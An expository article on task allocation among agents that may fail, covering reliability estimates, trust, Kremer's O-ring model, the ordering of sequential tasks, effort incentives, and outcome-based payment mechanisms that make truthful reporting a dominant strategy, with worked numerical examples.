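# Task allocation among agents that depend on one another's success: reliability estimates and trust

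## Task allocation, reliability and trust: the basic ideas

Task allocation means deciding which agent attempts which task. An agent is any party that can take on work and make its own choices, whether a program, a robot, a company or a person. The problem arises wherever one party wants work done and several others could do it. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation in the Presence of Execution Uncertainty* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) mentions computing jobs for data centres, network maintenance for communications companies and loads for delivery firms. The standard economic methods compare agents by cost and assume that whoever receives a task will complete it. But real agents fail, some of them often, so the best allocation depends on how likely each one is to succeed. Nobody can observe that likelihood directly, so it has to be estimated from the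 agent's own claims, its past results and the opinions of others, any of which can mislead.

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described an early scheme in which agents bid for tasks. A computer in a network that has a task to hand out becomes the manager of that task and broadcasts an announcement: a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them. The manager then awards the contract to the bidder it finds most suitable, and the winner may split the task up and become a manager in its turn. In Smith's simulated example, a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic, a bid lists the bidder's position and its sensors. It contains no price and no chance of success. If a contractor fails, the manager can detect the failure and announce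 the task again. (In systems built from language models, the counterpart of the manager is an orchestrator, an agent or program that hands tasks to other agents.)

Announcing a task again after a failure is reasonable when there is plenty of time and each attempt uses few resources. When attempts use more, the first allocation decision should already account for the chance of failure.

### What an attempt is worth

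In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) set out a model that Ramchurn and colleagues later extended. For every task, each agent has a cost of attempting it and a probability of success, which is the chance that the agent completes the task if it tries. The agent bears the cost whether or not it succeeds. A party called the centre collects reports from the agents, assigns the tasks, makes the payments and gains some value from each completed task. The expected welfare of an allocation is the expected value of the completed tasks minus the expected cost of attempting them. A task of value *V* assigned to an agent with probability of success *p* and cost *c* therefore contributes *pV − c*. Payments cancel out because the agents receive whatever the centre pays. The efficient allocation is the one with the highest expected welfare.

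Ramchurn and colleagues use two data centres to show why cost alone is a poor guide. One charges £10 for a job and always succeeds, while the other charges £5 and succeeds one time in ten. If the job is worth £20 to the customer, hiring the first yields 20 − 10 = £10. Hiring the second yields 0.1 × 20 − 5 = −£3 on average, which is worse than leaving the job undone. The cheaper centre would still be the worse choice for a more valuable job, since it only breaks even when the job is worth £50, and the reliable centre would then yield £40.

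For the £20 job, the cheap centre is better than doing nothing if its probability of success is above 25%, and better than the reliable centre if that probability is above 75%. An error in the customer's estimate therefore does harm only if the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of one of these thresholds. For example, a customer who mistakes 70% for 80% will choose the wrong centre, but mistaking 10% for 20% won't affect the choice.

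When several tasks are independent, the expected welfare from each can be added together. Porter and colleagues give the example of a company with two projects, worth 300 and 200, and two contractors. For the first project, one contractor has a cost of 100 and an 80% chance of success, and the other has a cost of 80 and a 70% chance. The more expensive contractor is the better choice, with an expected welfare of 140 compared with 130. For the second project, the efficient choice is the other contractor, who has a cost of 90 and a 90% chance of success, which gives an expected welfare of 90. The total expected welfare is 230.

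That addition depends on each project having value without the other. An all-must-succeed task has value only if every part succeeds. If the two projects formed such a task, the company would collect its 500 only when both contractors delivered, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and expected welfare would drop to 170. A one-is-enough task has value if any attempt succeeds. For example, two independent attempts at the first project, with 80% and 70% chances of success, would both fail only 6% of the time.

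The model also assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they value a sure gain of 10 and an even chance of 20 equally. A small contractor that one bad job could ruin would prefer the sure gain.

### Where beliefs about reliability come from

A reliability estimate is someone's belief about an agent's probability of success. It can come from the agent itself, which may know more than anyone else about its own staff and equipment. A customer can also form a direct-experience estimate, based only on its own past dealings with the agent, and can consult the agent's reputation, which is what others report about the agent's past reliability. A peer report is one agent's statement of its estimate of another agent's probability of success. Trust is the overall estimate that combines direct experience with reputation.

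Researchers use "confidence" and "trust" in different ways. Ramchurn and colleagues call the estimate from direct experience "confidence", but the word is better used for how certain an estimate is. Nine successes in ten jobs and 900 in a thousand both suggest a reliability of 90%, but the second record justifies far more confidence. *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), defines trust more broadly, as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or return a favour, when it could gain by defecting. That definition includes motives. When trust means an estimate of success, it is a number between 0 and 1, and motives matter only to the extent that they affect the result.

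A customer with ten past jobs at a data centre can learn from another customer's fifty. Suppose nine of the ten succeeded and thirty of the fifty, which suggests reliabilities of 90% and 60%. A common way to compute trust is to take a weighted average of such estimates, and the choice of weights can change which centre the customer should hire. Equal weights give 75%, while weights proportional to the number of jobs give 65%. If this is the £5 data centre and the job is worth £20, it is the better choice at the customer's own estimate of 90%, ties with the £10 centre at 75%, and is the worse choice at 65%.

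Pooling also assumes that the two customers mean the same thing by success. One may care about speed and the other about security or output quality. Worse, a witness may lie. Ramchurn and colleagues note in their survey that an agent competing for the same work can gain by lying about its rivals' performance. Statistical trust models try to discount false reports by comparing them with the customer's own experience.

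### Why agents fail

An agent may make a full effort and still fail, as when a disk breaks halfway through a job. It may secure the contract and then deliberately skip the work because doing so saves resources. It may also act against its own interest, and in the extreme case take on a job in order to sabotage it.

Porter and colleagues model failures that occur despite full effort. They argue that many of their results also hold when agents fail deliberately, because their payment rules tie an agent's earnings to the welfare of the whole system, so an agent loses more than it saves by skipping worthwhile work. They leave irrational and malicious agents to future work. Such agents do direct damage and also change what the rational agents should do, which makes the situation hard to model.

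How well an agent's track record predicts failure depends on the cause of the failure. Breakdowns tend to recur at a similar rate as long as the equipment and the work stay the same, so past results are a fair guide to them. Past results are a much weaker guide to an agent that chooses when to fail. According to the survey, an agent in a system that anyone may join can sell poor goods, leave as soon as it has the money and return under a new identity with no record. An estimate of reliability therefore has to cover both the agent's ability to do the work and its willingness to do it.

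### Shared goals and separate interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as AI research aimed at helping individuals, human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Researchers in this field study how agents understand one another, communicate and make commitments they will keep, and what institutions help them do so.

Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a scale according to how far the parties' interests agree. At one end is pure common interest, where whatever benefits one agent benefits the others. Smith's contract net belongs there, because its computers work on one problem and none of them gains by overstating what its sensors can do. Knowing who is able can still be a serious difficulty in such a team, because an honest agent may misjudge itself. A contractor may believe that its work was good enough when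 the customer thinks it was not.

Most situations fall in the middle of the scale, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues place the problems of trust, deception and commitment here. A contractor and its customer both want the job to succeed, but the contractor also wants to be the one who gets it, on good terms. The customer must still find out who is able to do the job, and must now also get honest reports from parties that have reasons to distort them. It can form better beliefs about each partner, or work under rules that give those parties an incentive to be honest. Ramchurn and colleagues, in the survey, treat the two approaches as complementary, since rules that guarantee honesty can reduce efficiency and beliefs alone may be inadequate when uncertainty is great.

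### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies such rules. A scheme uses the agents' reports to determine who attempts which task and what the centre pays. It is incentive compatible if an agent does best by reporting truthfully. In the stronger form of incentive compatibility, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report. The weaker form, ex-post equilibrium, requires only that truthful reporting be best when the others are truthful, whatever their abilities. The difference matters when agents depend on one another. For example, a haulier on the second leg of a route can lose money if the haulier on the first leg has exaggerated its own reliability, and may then do better by misreporting too.

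A scheme is individually rational if a truthful agent does not expect to lose by taking part. This condition applies only to the average outcome, and Porter and colleagues stress that an agent may still lose money on a particular job.

Nisan proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that considering only schemes in which agents state their private information directly does not limit what a designer can achieve through dominant strategies. The designer can replace any scheme that reaches its result through dominant strategies with one that asks each agent for its true private information and then carries out that agent's dominant strategy on its behalf. The result and the payments stay the same.

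The classic example of an incentive compatible scheme assumes that nobody fails and only costs are private. Suppose a company values a job at 300, and contractor A can do it at a cost of 100 and contractor B at a cost of 150. If the company paid the winner its own bid, A would want to bid just below B and would have to guess B's bid. If A expected B to bid 180 and so bid 170, B could win by bidding 160, and the work would cost B 50 more than it would have cost A.

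A reverse second-price auction, in which the bidders are selling, removes the guesswork from bidding. The lowest bidder gets the job, and the centre pays it the second-lowest bid. If A and B honestly bid their costs of 100 and 150, A wins, receives 150 and gains 50. A's bid does not set A's payment, so any other bid below 150 would also bring it 150, while a bid above 150 would lose it the job and the gain. B could win only by bidding below 100, and would then receive 100 for work that costs it 150. Each contractor in effect faces a fixed price, its rival's bid, and an honest bid wins the job exactly when that price covers the contractor's cost. This holds whether or not the rival is honest, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Porter and colleagues also cap the payment at what the job is worth to the centre, which makes no award if every bid is higher than that.

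The auction is a special case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which pays each agent what it adds to the welfare of everyone else, including the centre. If A does the job, the company gets its 300 and B has no costs, so the others' welfare is 300. Without A, B would do the job, and their welfare would be 300 − 150 = 150. A therefore adds 150 and is paid that amount, which is the second-lowest bid. B's presence doesn't change the others' welfare, so B is paid nothing.

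To see why the principle works in general, let *W* be total welfare under the chosen allocation and *h* the best welfare the others could reach without a given agent. The centre pays the agent the others' welfare under the chosen allocation, minus *h*. After its own costs, the agent is left with *W − h*. Its report cannot change *h*, so it can gain only by raising *W*, and the centre already picks the allocation with the highest *W* if the reports are true. The agent does not lose by joining, because the centre could have left it idle, so *W* is never below *h*. The centre bears the expense, here paying 150 for work that costs 100.

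When agents may fail, the centre's value depends on the winner's true probability of success as well as on who wins. The usual remedy is an outcome-based payment, which the centre sets after the work according to which tasks succeeded. Even then, an honest report can be wrong if the belief behind it is wrong, and a centre with sound estimates can still choose badly. Regret measures how much worse a choice does than the best one available. For example, a customer who hires the £5 data centre because it is cheap has a regret of 13. Allocating tasks well among agents that may fail therefore requires a source of reliability estimates, honest reports from those who hold them, and a decision that uses them well.

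## How dependence between tasks changes who should do what

A customer with several independent tasks can look for the best agent for each one separately. This can go wrong when the value of one task depends on whether another succeeds, because what a reliable agent adds then depends on who does the other tasks. The best-known model of this situation comes from development economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction.

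### The O-ring model

In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, *q*, is the percentage of the product's value that survives the worker's contribution on average. A *q* of 0.95 fits a worker who performs the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. It fits equally well a worker who always takes 5% off the product's value. For workers who either succeed or ruin everything, *q* is the probability of success, and the product is an all-must-succeed task. Expected production is:

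*E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B*

Here *k* is the amount of capital, such as machinery, the exponent *α* sets how strongly output rises with capital, and *B* is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. Because the *q*s are multiplied, production would fall by 75% if everyone who does two of the tasks, say accounting and machine maintenance, became half as skilled, even if all the other workers were as good as before. The model assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

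Kremer's central result is that firms group workers of similar skill. A small increase in one worker's *q* raises output in proportion to the product of the other workers' *q*s. A firm whose other workers rarely make mistakes therefore gains the most from a more reliable worker, and bids the most for that worker. In a competitive market, the most reliable workers end up together in some firms and the least reliable in others. This grouping is also efficient, so a centre that assigned the workers would group them the same way.

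### Which agents to put together

Suppose four agents have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and a centre has to form two teams of two, each with its own project. If both members must succeed, the team of reliable agents succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other team with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which gives 1.06 expected successes. Two mixed teams would each succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which gives 0.90.

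The best grouping reverses when one success is enough, as when both members attempt the same job independently. The reliable pair fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the unreliable pair with probability 0.25, so the expected number of successes is 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74. A mixed team fails with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so two mixed teams have 1.90 expected successes.

A single inequality proves both results. For any two numbers *a* and *b*, (*a* − *b*)² is at least zero, so *a*² + *b*² is at least 2*ab*. When both members must succeed, and *a* and *b* are the two probabilities of success, matched teams produce *a*² + *b*² expected successes and mixed teams produce 2*ab*, so matching is never worse. When one success is enough, and *a* and *b* are the probabilities of failure, the same expressions give the expected number of failed projects, so matching is never better.

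If both agents in a team must succeed, replacing one that has a 0.5 chance of success with one that has a 0.9 chance raises the team's chance by 0.36 when the partner's chance is 0.9 (0.4 × 0.9), but by only 0.20 when it is 0.5. If one success is enough, the better agent makes a difference only when its partner fails, so the same replacement adds 0.04 with the 0.9 partner and 0.20 with the 0.5 partner. Kremer gives the example of a pilot and a backup pilot, where the best arrangement pairs the most skilled with the least skilled.

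For teams of two with equally valuable projects, the centre needs only a ranking of the agents. It should pair the best with the second best if both members must succeed, and the best with the worst if one success is enough. Errors in the reliability estimates do no harm if they leave the ranking unchanged. A centre that knew nothing about the agents and formed teams at random would pair the two reliable ones one time in three. When both members must succeed, it would expect about 0.95 successful projects, about 0.11 fewer than if it knew the ranking.

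Kremer also considers a labour market in which nobody, not even the workers, observes skill directly, and firms group workers by test score. On a logarithmic scale, a firm's estimate of a worker's skill is a weighted average of the worker's score and the typical skill of the population. The weight on the score is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If that share is one half, a worker who scores 0.9 in a population with a typical skill of 0.5 gets an estimate of about 0.67. Workers in this version have no private knowledge of their skill to misreport, so the quality of the allocation depends on the quality of the test.

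### How small failure rates add up

The more tasks a job requires, the less likely it is to succeed, because the tasks' success probabilities multiply. If each of ten required tasks independently succeeds with probability 0.95, the job succeeds with probability 0.60. If each task's probability falls by five percentage points to 0.90, the job's falls to 0.35, so it usually fails.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of language models on long tasks, points out that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. The chance of completing a task without a mistake falls to one half after about 7 steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.90, 14 steps at 0.95 and 69 steps at 0.99.

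More reliable agents should therefore take on more complex jobs, which is another of Kremer's results. Suppose a product with five tasks is worth 1, a product with ten tasks is worth 1.5, and both cost the same to attempt. A team that completes each task with probability 0.95 expects 0.90 from the complex product and 0.77 from the simple one. A team that completes each task with probability 0.90 expects 0.52 from the complex product and 0.59 from the simple one, so it should make the simple one.

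Splitting a job into more tasks doesn't always make it riskier. Kremer points out that a waiter's work could count as one task with a *q* of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a *q* of about 0.99 each. Dividing a job among more agents lowers its chance of success only if the division creates new ways to fail, such as one agent misunderstanding what another hands over.

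All these figures assume that failures are independent. If ten tasks run on one server and fail only when the server does, which happens 10% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.90, compared with 0.35 if the failures were independent. When only one of several agents needs to succeed, a shared cause of failure lowers the chance of success, because a backup on the same server fails whenever the original does.

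Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found strong dependence between the steps of a single agent's work. They studied 2,518 runs in which language-model agents worked on software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the software and computer-use runs, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. But agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps misses both effects. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also reports that real performance departs from the independent-error model in both directions.

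The choice of agent should take into account how well each agent recovers from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a simple model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error or beyond repair. Long-run survival in this model depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers, so an agent that makes more mistakes but catches them may be the better choice for a long job. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered because the environment exposed those errors. A centre may therefore gain as much from adding checks between tasks as from finding a more accurate agent.

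### When a failure stops the work

The order of the tasks hasn't mattered so far, because the agents attempted all of them. If work stops at the first failure, the order determines how much the centre spends before it discovers that the job can't succeed.

Suppose a job needs two tasks. Task A costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5, while task B costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the centre starts with A, it pays 1, plus another 4 in the half of cases where A succeeds, for an expected cost of 3. If it starts with B, the expected cost is 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9. Both tasks succeed with probability 0.45 in either order, so starting with B costs the centre 1.9 more on average for the same chance of success.

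If each task has cost *c* and probability of success *p*, the expected cost is *c*_A + *p*_A × *c*_B when A goes first and *c*_B + *p*_B × *c*_A when B goes first. A should therefore go first if *c*_A / (1 − *p*_A) is smaller than *c*_B / (1 − *p*_B). In the example, these ratios are 2 and 40. The job should start with low-cost tasks that are likely to fail. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 independently established that sorting by this ratio gives the best order for any number of tasks, provided that the tasks can be done in any order.

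In a one-is-enough task, the work stops at the first success. The corresponding rule, given in Ünlüyurt's (2025) review *Sequential testing problem*, is to start with the agent that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success. Suppose two agents each charge 2 and succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If both must succeed, the centre should start with the less reliable agent, at an expected cost of 3 instead of 3.8. If one success is enough, it should start with the more reliable agent, at an expected cost of 2.2 instead of 3.

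These rules need good estimates. The all-must-succeed rule divides by the probability of failure, so small errors about very reliable agents matter a great deal. An agent with a 0.99 probability of success has twice the ratio of an equally costly agent at 0.98. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) addresses this by giving each probability of failure a range instead of a single value and looking for the testing plan with the lowest expected cost in the worst case. Ünlüyurt reports that when failures depend on one another, finding the best order becomes NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

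Sometimes the order of the stages is fixed and the centre can only decide who works on which. Kremer shows that the more reliable workers should do the later stages, because a mistake there destroys a more valuable half-finished product. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands. Suppose a workshop starts 100 canvases, and one painter succeeds half the time and the other nine times in ten. If the less reliable painter goes first, 50 canvases survive and the other painter finishes 45 of them. If they swap stages, 90 canvases survive the first stage and the workshop again finishes 45, but the painters make 190 attempts instead of 150.

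The best agent for a step may also depend on who does the neighbouring steps, so comparing candidates one step at a time can miss the best allocation. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI, where AI can carry out several adjacent steps as one chain. They find that it may be best to give AI a step at which people have the advantage if that step is part of such a chain.

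### When agents choose whether to try

In the examples so far, agents attempt whatever the centre assigns to them. Suppose instead that two agents each decide whether to attempt their half of a job that succeeds only if both halves do. An attempt costs 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.9, and each agent gains 1 if the job succeeds. An agent that thinks the other will attempt with probability *x* expects 0.9 × 0.9 × *x* − 0.3 from attempting, and nothing from staying idle. It should attempt only if *x* is at least 0.3 / 0.81, or about 0.37.

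If each agent expects the other to work, both work, and each gains 0.51 on average. If each expects the other to stay idle, neither works or gains anything. In both cases the expectations are correct and neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice, so both outcomes are equilibria.

A low estimate of the partner's ability has the same effect as doubt about its willingness, because an agent needs at least a one-in-three chance that its partner will both try and succeed. If it puts the partner's probability of success at 0.3, it won't try even when it is certain that the partner will. An agent that is too optimistic will work, see failures and learn from them. But when both agents are too pessimistic, neither tries, so they never get the evidence that would correct their estimates.

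Kremer describes a similar trap in a labour market where workers choose how much education to get, then take a test whose score affects their pay. If employers expect members of an ethnic group to have little education, they pay those workers less for any given score and reward improvements in the score less. Members of the group then have less reason to study, which makes the employers' expectation come true. Under some conditions, two groups with the same underlying abilities can end up with different levels of skill.

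Jobs that need only one agent to succeed create the opposite problem. With the same numbers, an agent whose partner is certain to try would add only 0.09 to the chance of success, at a cost of 0.3. It should work only if it puts the chance of its partner trying below about 0.74. Each agent would prefer to leave the job to the other, and confidence that the other will try gives it a reason to stay idle.

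### Rewarding effort in a joint project

A centre can use rewards to rule out the outcome in which nobody works. *Incentives in Effort Games* (Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2008) studies how large the rewards have to be. Each agent in the model is responsible for one task, which is more likely to succeed if the agent makes a costly effort. A rule determines which combinations of successful tasks make the whole project succeed. The centre knows every agent's cost and probabilities of success, but it can't see who made an effort or which tasks succeeded, so it can only promise each agent a reward that is paid if the whole project succeeds.

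An agent gains from effort if the reward, multiplied by the amount the effort adds to the project's chance of success, exceeds the cost of the effort. That amount depends on how often the agent's task is decisive, meaning that the project succeeds if the task does and fails otherwise. The Banzhaf index, a measure from the study of voting power, is the share of all combinations of the other tasks' results in which the task is decisive. In a project with three tasks, that share is one in four if all must succeed and two in four if any two successes are enough. Suppose the other tasks each succeed half the time, and effort turns certain failure of the agent's own task into certain success. The reward must then exceed four times the agent's cost in the first project and twice its cost in the second. Bachrach and Rosenschein prove that finding the smallest sufficient reward is in general at least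 as hard as computing the Banzhaf index, for which no fast general method is known.

Projects in which every task must succeed are much easier to analyse. Suppose each of *n* tasks succeeds with probability *w* if its agent works and *s* if its agent shirks. The worst case for an agent who works is that all the others shirk, since their tasks then all succeed with probability only *sⁿ⁻¹*. A reward for project success above *c* / (*sⁿ⁻¹*(*w* − *s*)) covers the agent's cost of working, *c*, even in that case, so working is a dominant strategy (the choice here is whether to work, not whether to report honestly). For three agents with costs of 1, 2 and 3, and success probabilities of 0.9 with effort and 0.5 without, the rewards must be just above 10, 20 and 30, for a total just above 60.

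The centre can pay less if the agents reason about one another. It first offers one agent enough to work whatever the others do. The next agent can count on that effort, so it needs a smaller reward relative to its cost, and so on. Bachrach and Rosenschein show that the cheapest scheme starts with the agent whose effort costs least, because the agent who can count on nobody else needs the largest reward per unit of cost. In the example, the rewards fall to about 10, 11.1 and 9.3, a total of 30.4. Starting with the most costly agent would bring the total to 44.2. The scheme is risky because each agent must know what the centre has promised the earlier ones and trust them to respond.

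This method can give agents with identical abilities and costs very different rewards. If all three agents had a cost of 1, their rewards would be about 10, 5.6 and 3.1. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* had already shown that the best scheme may have to reward identical agents differently. In its model, every agent must receive a different reward if and only if the project has increasing returns to scale, meaning that one agent's effort adds more when others also work.

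No reward for joint success, however large, can solve the earlier example with two agents. There, an idle agent's task always fails, so *s* is zero and the formula requires an infinite reward. An agent who expects its partner to stay idle expects no reward even if it works. The centre would need to see which tasks succeeded and pay each agent for its own results.

Even when motivating everyone is possible, it may not be worth the expense. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial agency*, study which agents a profit-seeking centre should motivate. In their example, two agents each succeed with probability 0.75 if they work and 0.25 if they shirk, and effort costs 1. If both must succeed, the centre should motivate neither agent when the project is worth less than 6 to it, and both when it is worth more. If one success is enough, the centre should motivate one agent once the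 project is worth about 5.8, and the second only once it is worth about 103. With any number of identical agents, the centre should go from motivating none to motivating all at once if all must succeed, and add them one by one as the project's value rises if one success is enough.

The centre would pay less if it could observe effort, because it would only have to cover each agent's cost. In the example where both agents must succeed, it would motivate both once the project was worth 4, and its expected gain from a project worth 6 would rise from 0.375 to 1.375. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that monitoring can be particularly valuable when agents' efforts complement one another.

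Their scheme also depends on the agents' confidence in each other. They assume that if several equilibria exist, the centre can suggest its preferred one to the agents. To get both agents to work in the all-must-succeed example, the centre promises each 8/3 on success. That only just covers an agent's effort cost of 1 if the other agent is certain to work. If the other shirks, effort adds just 1/8 to the chance of success, which is worth only 1/3 to the agent, so shirking by both is also an equilibrium. The centre could rule it out by offering one agent slightly more than 8, but the total reward would then double from 16/3 to 32/3.

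In all these reward schemes, the centre already knows the agents' costs and probabilities of success. In *Combinatorial Contract Design*, a survey of later work on such contracts, Feldman (2025) distinguishes motivating hidden effort from eliciting private information, which belongs to mechanism design.

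## Paying contractors by whether the job gets done

A contractor usually knows its own cost and probability of success better than its customer does, and may gain by misstating them. Porter and colleagues look for schemes that make honesty the contractor's best choice. In their model, a centre assigns the tasks and offers contracts that set a payment for each possible result.

### Why simpler payments fail

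Porter and colleagues use an example with one job, worth 210 to the centre, and three agents who could do it:

| Agent | Cost of attempting | Probability of success | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

The efficient choice is agent 3. Suppose the centre picks the agent whose report implies the highest expected welfare, and pays it 120 for success and nothing for failure. Agent 1 would expect a profit of 0.5 × 120 − 30 = 30 from the job, agent 2 would expect 20 and agent 3 would expect 48. All three want the job, and their reports affect only who gets it, so each does best by claiming certain success at no cost. The centre then learns nothing from the reports, and if it chose at random among the agents, expected welfare would average about 105.

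The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves formula, which pays the winner what it adds to everyone else's welfare, fails too. That welfare includes the centre's expected value from the job, which the formula calculates from the probability of success the winner reports. Suppose the job is worth 210 to the centre, attempts are free, and the two best agents have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If both are honest, the formula pays the winner 0.9 × 210 − 0.8 × 210 = 21. If the winner instead reported a probability of 1, it would collect 42 for the same work.

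Porter, Ronen and colleagues observe in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013, first presented at a conference in 2002) that the problem affects every rule without fines. If attempts are free and no payment is ever negative, an agent can't end up worse off by winning the job, so it might as well claim it is certain to succeed.

### The contract for a single job

Porter and colleagues' solution is to base payment on the outcome. The centre uses the agents' reports to calculate expected welfare, then gives the job to the agent with the highest figure, or to nobody if every figure is negative. Let *V* be the value of the job and *h* the best expected welfare available without the winner. The winner receives *V − h* if it succeeds and pays a fine of *h* if it fails. The other agents receive nothing.

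In the example, agent 3 wins. Without agent 3, the centre would hire agent 2 for an expected welfare of 110, so agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. After its cost of 60, it expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19, which equals what its participation adds to expected welfare (129 − 110). In effect, agent 3 buys the job for 110 and collects the full 210 if it succeeds, so the centre ends up with 110 whether or not the job gets done.

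Suppose agent 1 claims it is certain to succeed. It wins because it appears to offer a welfare of 180. The best alternative is now agent 3, so *h* is 129, and agent 1 would receive 81 for success and pay 129 for failure. Its expected payoff would be 0.5 × 81 − 0.5 × 129 − 30 = −54, whereas an honest report would have cost it nothing.

For the general proof, suppose an agent has true cost *c* and true probability of success *p*. The other agents' reports determine *h*, so the agent can't influence it. Its expected gain is *pV − c − h* if it gets the job and zero otherwise. It therefore wants the job only when its true expected welfare, *pV − c*, is greater than *h*, and an honest report wins the job in exactly those cases. A false report can only win it contracts with an expected loss or lose it profitable ones. This holds whether or not the other agents are honest, so truthful reporting is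 a dominant strategy. An honest agent also never expects to lose by taking part, and the centre always ends up with *h*, which is never negative.

The contract also gives the winner a reason to work. For agent 3, trying raises the expected payment by 0.9 × 210 = 189 and costs 60.

### Several independent jobs

With several tasks whose values add up, the centre can run the single-job scheme for each task separately. In the earlier example, the company has two projects, worth 300 and 200. The efficient allocation gives the first to a contractor with a cost of 100 and an 80% chance of success. Its rival would produce an expected welfare of 130 on that project, so the winner receives 170 for success, pays 130 for failure, and expects a profit of 10. The rival wins the second project, where it receives 140 for success, pays 60 for failure, and expects a profit of 30. The company keeps 130 + 60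 = 190 whether or not the projects succeed.

The scheme therefore still meets four conditions: telling the truth is a dominant strategy, honest agents don't expect to lose, the centre doesn't expect to lose, and the allocation is efficient. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks depend on one another, no scheme can always meet all four.

### When only the combination has value

Suppose the centre gains 3 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. Only agent 1 can do the first task and only agent 2 can do the second. Both agents always succeed, and each has a private cost of 0 or 2.

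Suppose some scheme meets all four conditions. If agent 1's cost is 2 and agent 2's is 0, doing both tasks creates a welfare of 1, so an efficient scheme must have both done. Agent 1 must then receive at least 2, or it would lose by taking part. If agent 1's cost is actually 0, it could claim a cost of 2, still get the task and collect at least 2. To keep it honest, the centre must pay it at least 2 for reporting the truth. The same applies to agent 2. So when both costs are 0, the centre pays at least 4 for a result worth 3, which contradicts the assumption that the centre doesn't expect to lose.

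No agent fails in this example. The difficulty arises because every agent must succeed, which makes each one indispensable and lets each demand a large share of the same value. The result also holds for any larger number of agents and tasks, because adding an agent who can't do anything, or a task that nobody values, doesn't change the argument.

If the centre is willing to lose money, the outcome-based scheme still meets the other three conditions. In this example, the scheme pays each agent 3, because neither task has any value without the other. The centre pays 6 in total and loses 3.

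### When one task has to wait for another

A different problem arises when an agent can't start until another has finished, because its earnings then depend on the other agent's true ability, which that agent may have misreported. If the earlier task fails, the later agent saves the cost of its own attempt but loses the chance to earn a reward.

Porter and colleagues show that the four conditions again conflict, even if the value of each task is separate. In their example, task 2 is worth 5 and can start only after task 1 succeeds. Agent 1 can do task 1 at a cost of 2 and task 2 at a cost of 1. Agent 2 claims it can do task 1 at a cost of 1, but it would always fail. If agent 1 reports honestly, the efficient allocation according to the reports gives task 1 to agent 2 and task 2 to agent 1. Agent 2 then fails, so agent 1 cannot start task 2.

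The centre can't pay agent 1 anything for a failed joint attempt, because an agent 1 that couldn't do task 2 would then pretend it could in order to collect the money. If that agent instead admitted it couldn't do the task, the centre would assign no tasks and gain nothing. The centre also couldn't charge agent 2, whose claim might be true, so it would have no money to pay agent 1.

But truth-telling is not a dominant strategy, because the capable agent 1 can gain by lying. If it reports that task 1 costs it nothing and task 2 costs it 4, the best allocation based on the reports gives it both tasks. The centre must then pay it at least 4, because the report might be true. The work costs agent 1 only 3, so it gains at least 1 by lying, whereas it would gain nothing by being honest.

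When tasks have to wait for one another and the centre also values only certain combinations, even a centre that accepts losses can't make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Suppose the centre needs either tasks 1 and 2 in sequence or task 3 alone. Only agent 1 can do task 1, and only agent 2 can do tasks 2 and 3. Depending on its costs, agent 2 may prefer the two-task sequence if agent 1 is reliable and task 3 if agent 1 isn't. Agent 2's best report then depends on agent 1's true reliability, which may differ from what agent 1 has claimed.

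### Honest as long as the others are

Porter and colleagues therefore settle for an ex-post equilibrium, in which telling the truth is an agent's best choice if the others do too. They change one part of the payment so that each agent receives the actual welfare of everyone else, calculated from what all the agents completed, minus the expected welfare available without that agent. If the others are honest, the agent's expected gain is again total expected welfare minus an amount it can't influence. This works for any dependence between tasks, as long as no task has to wait for itself, directly or indirectly.

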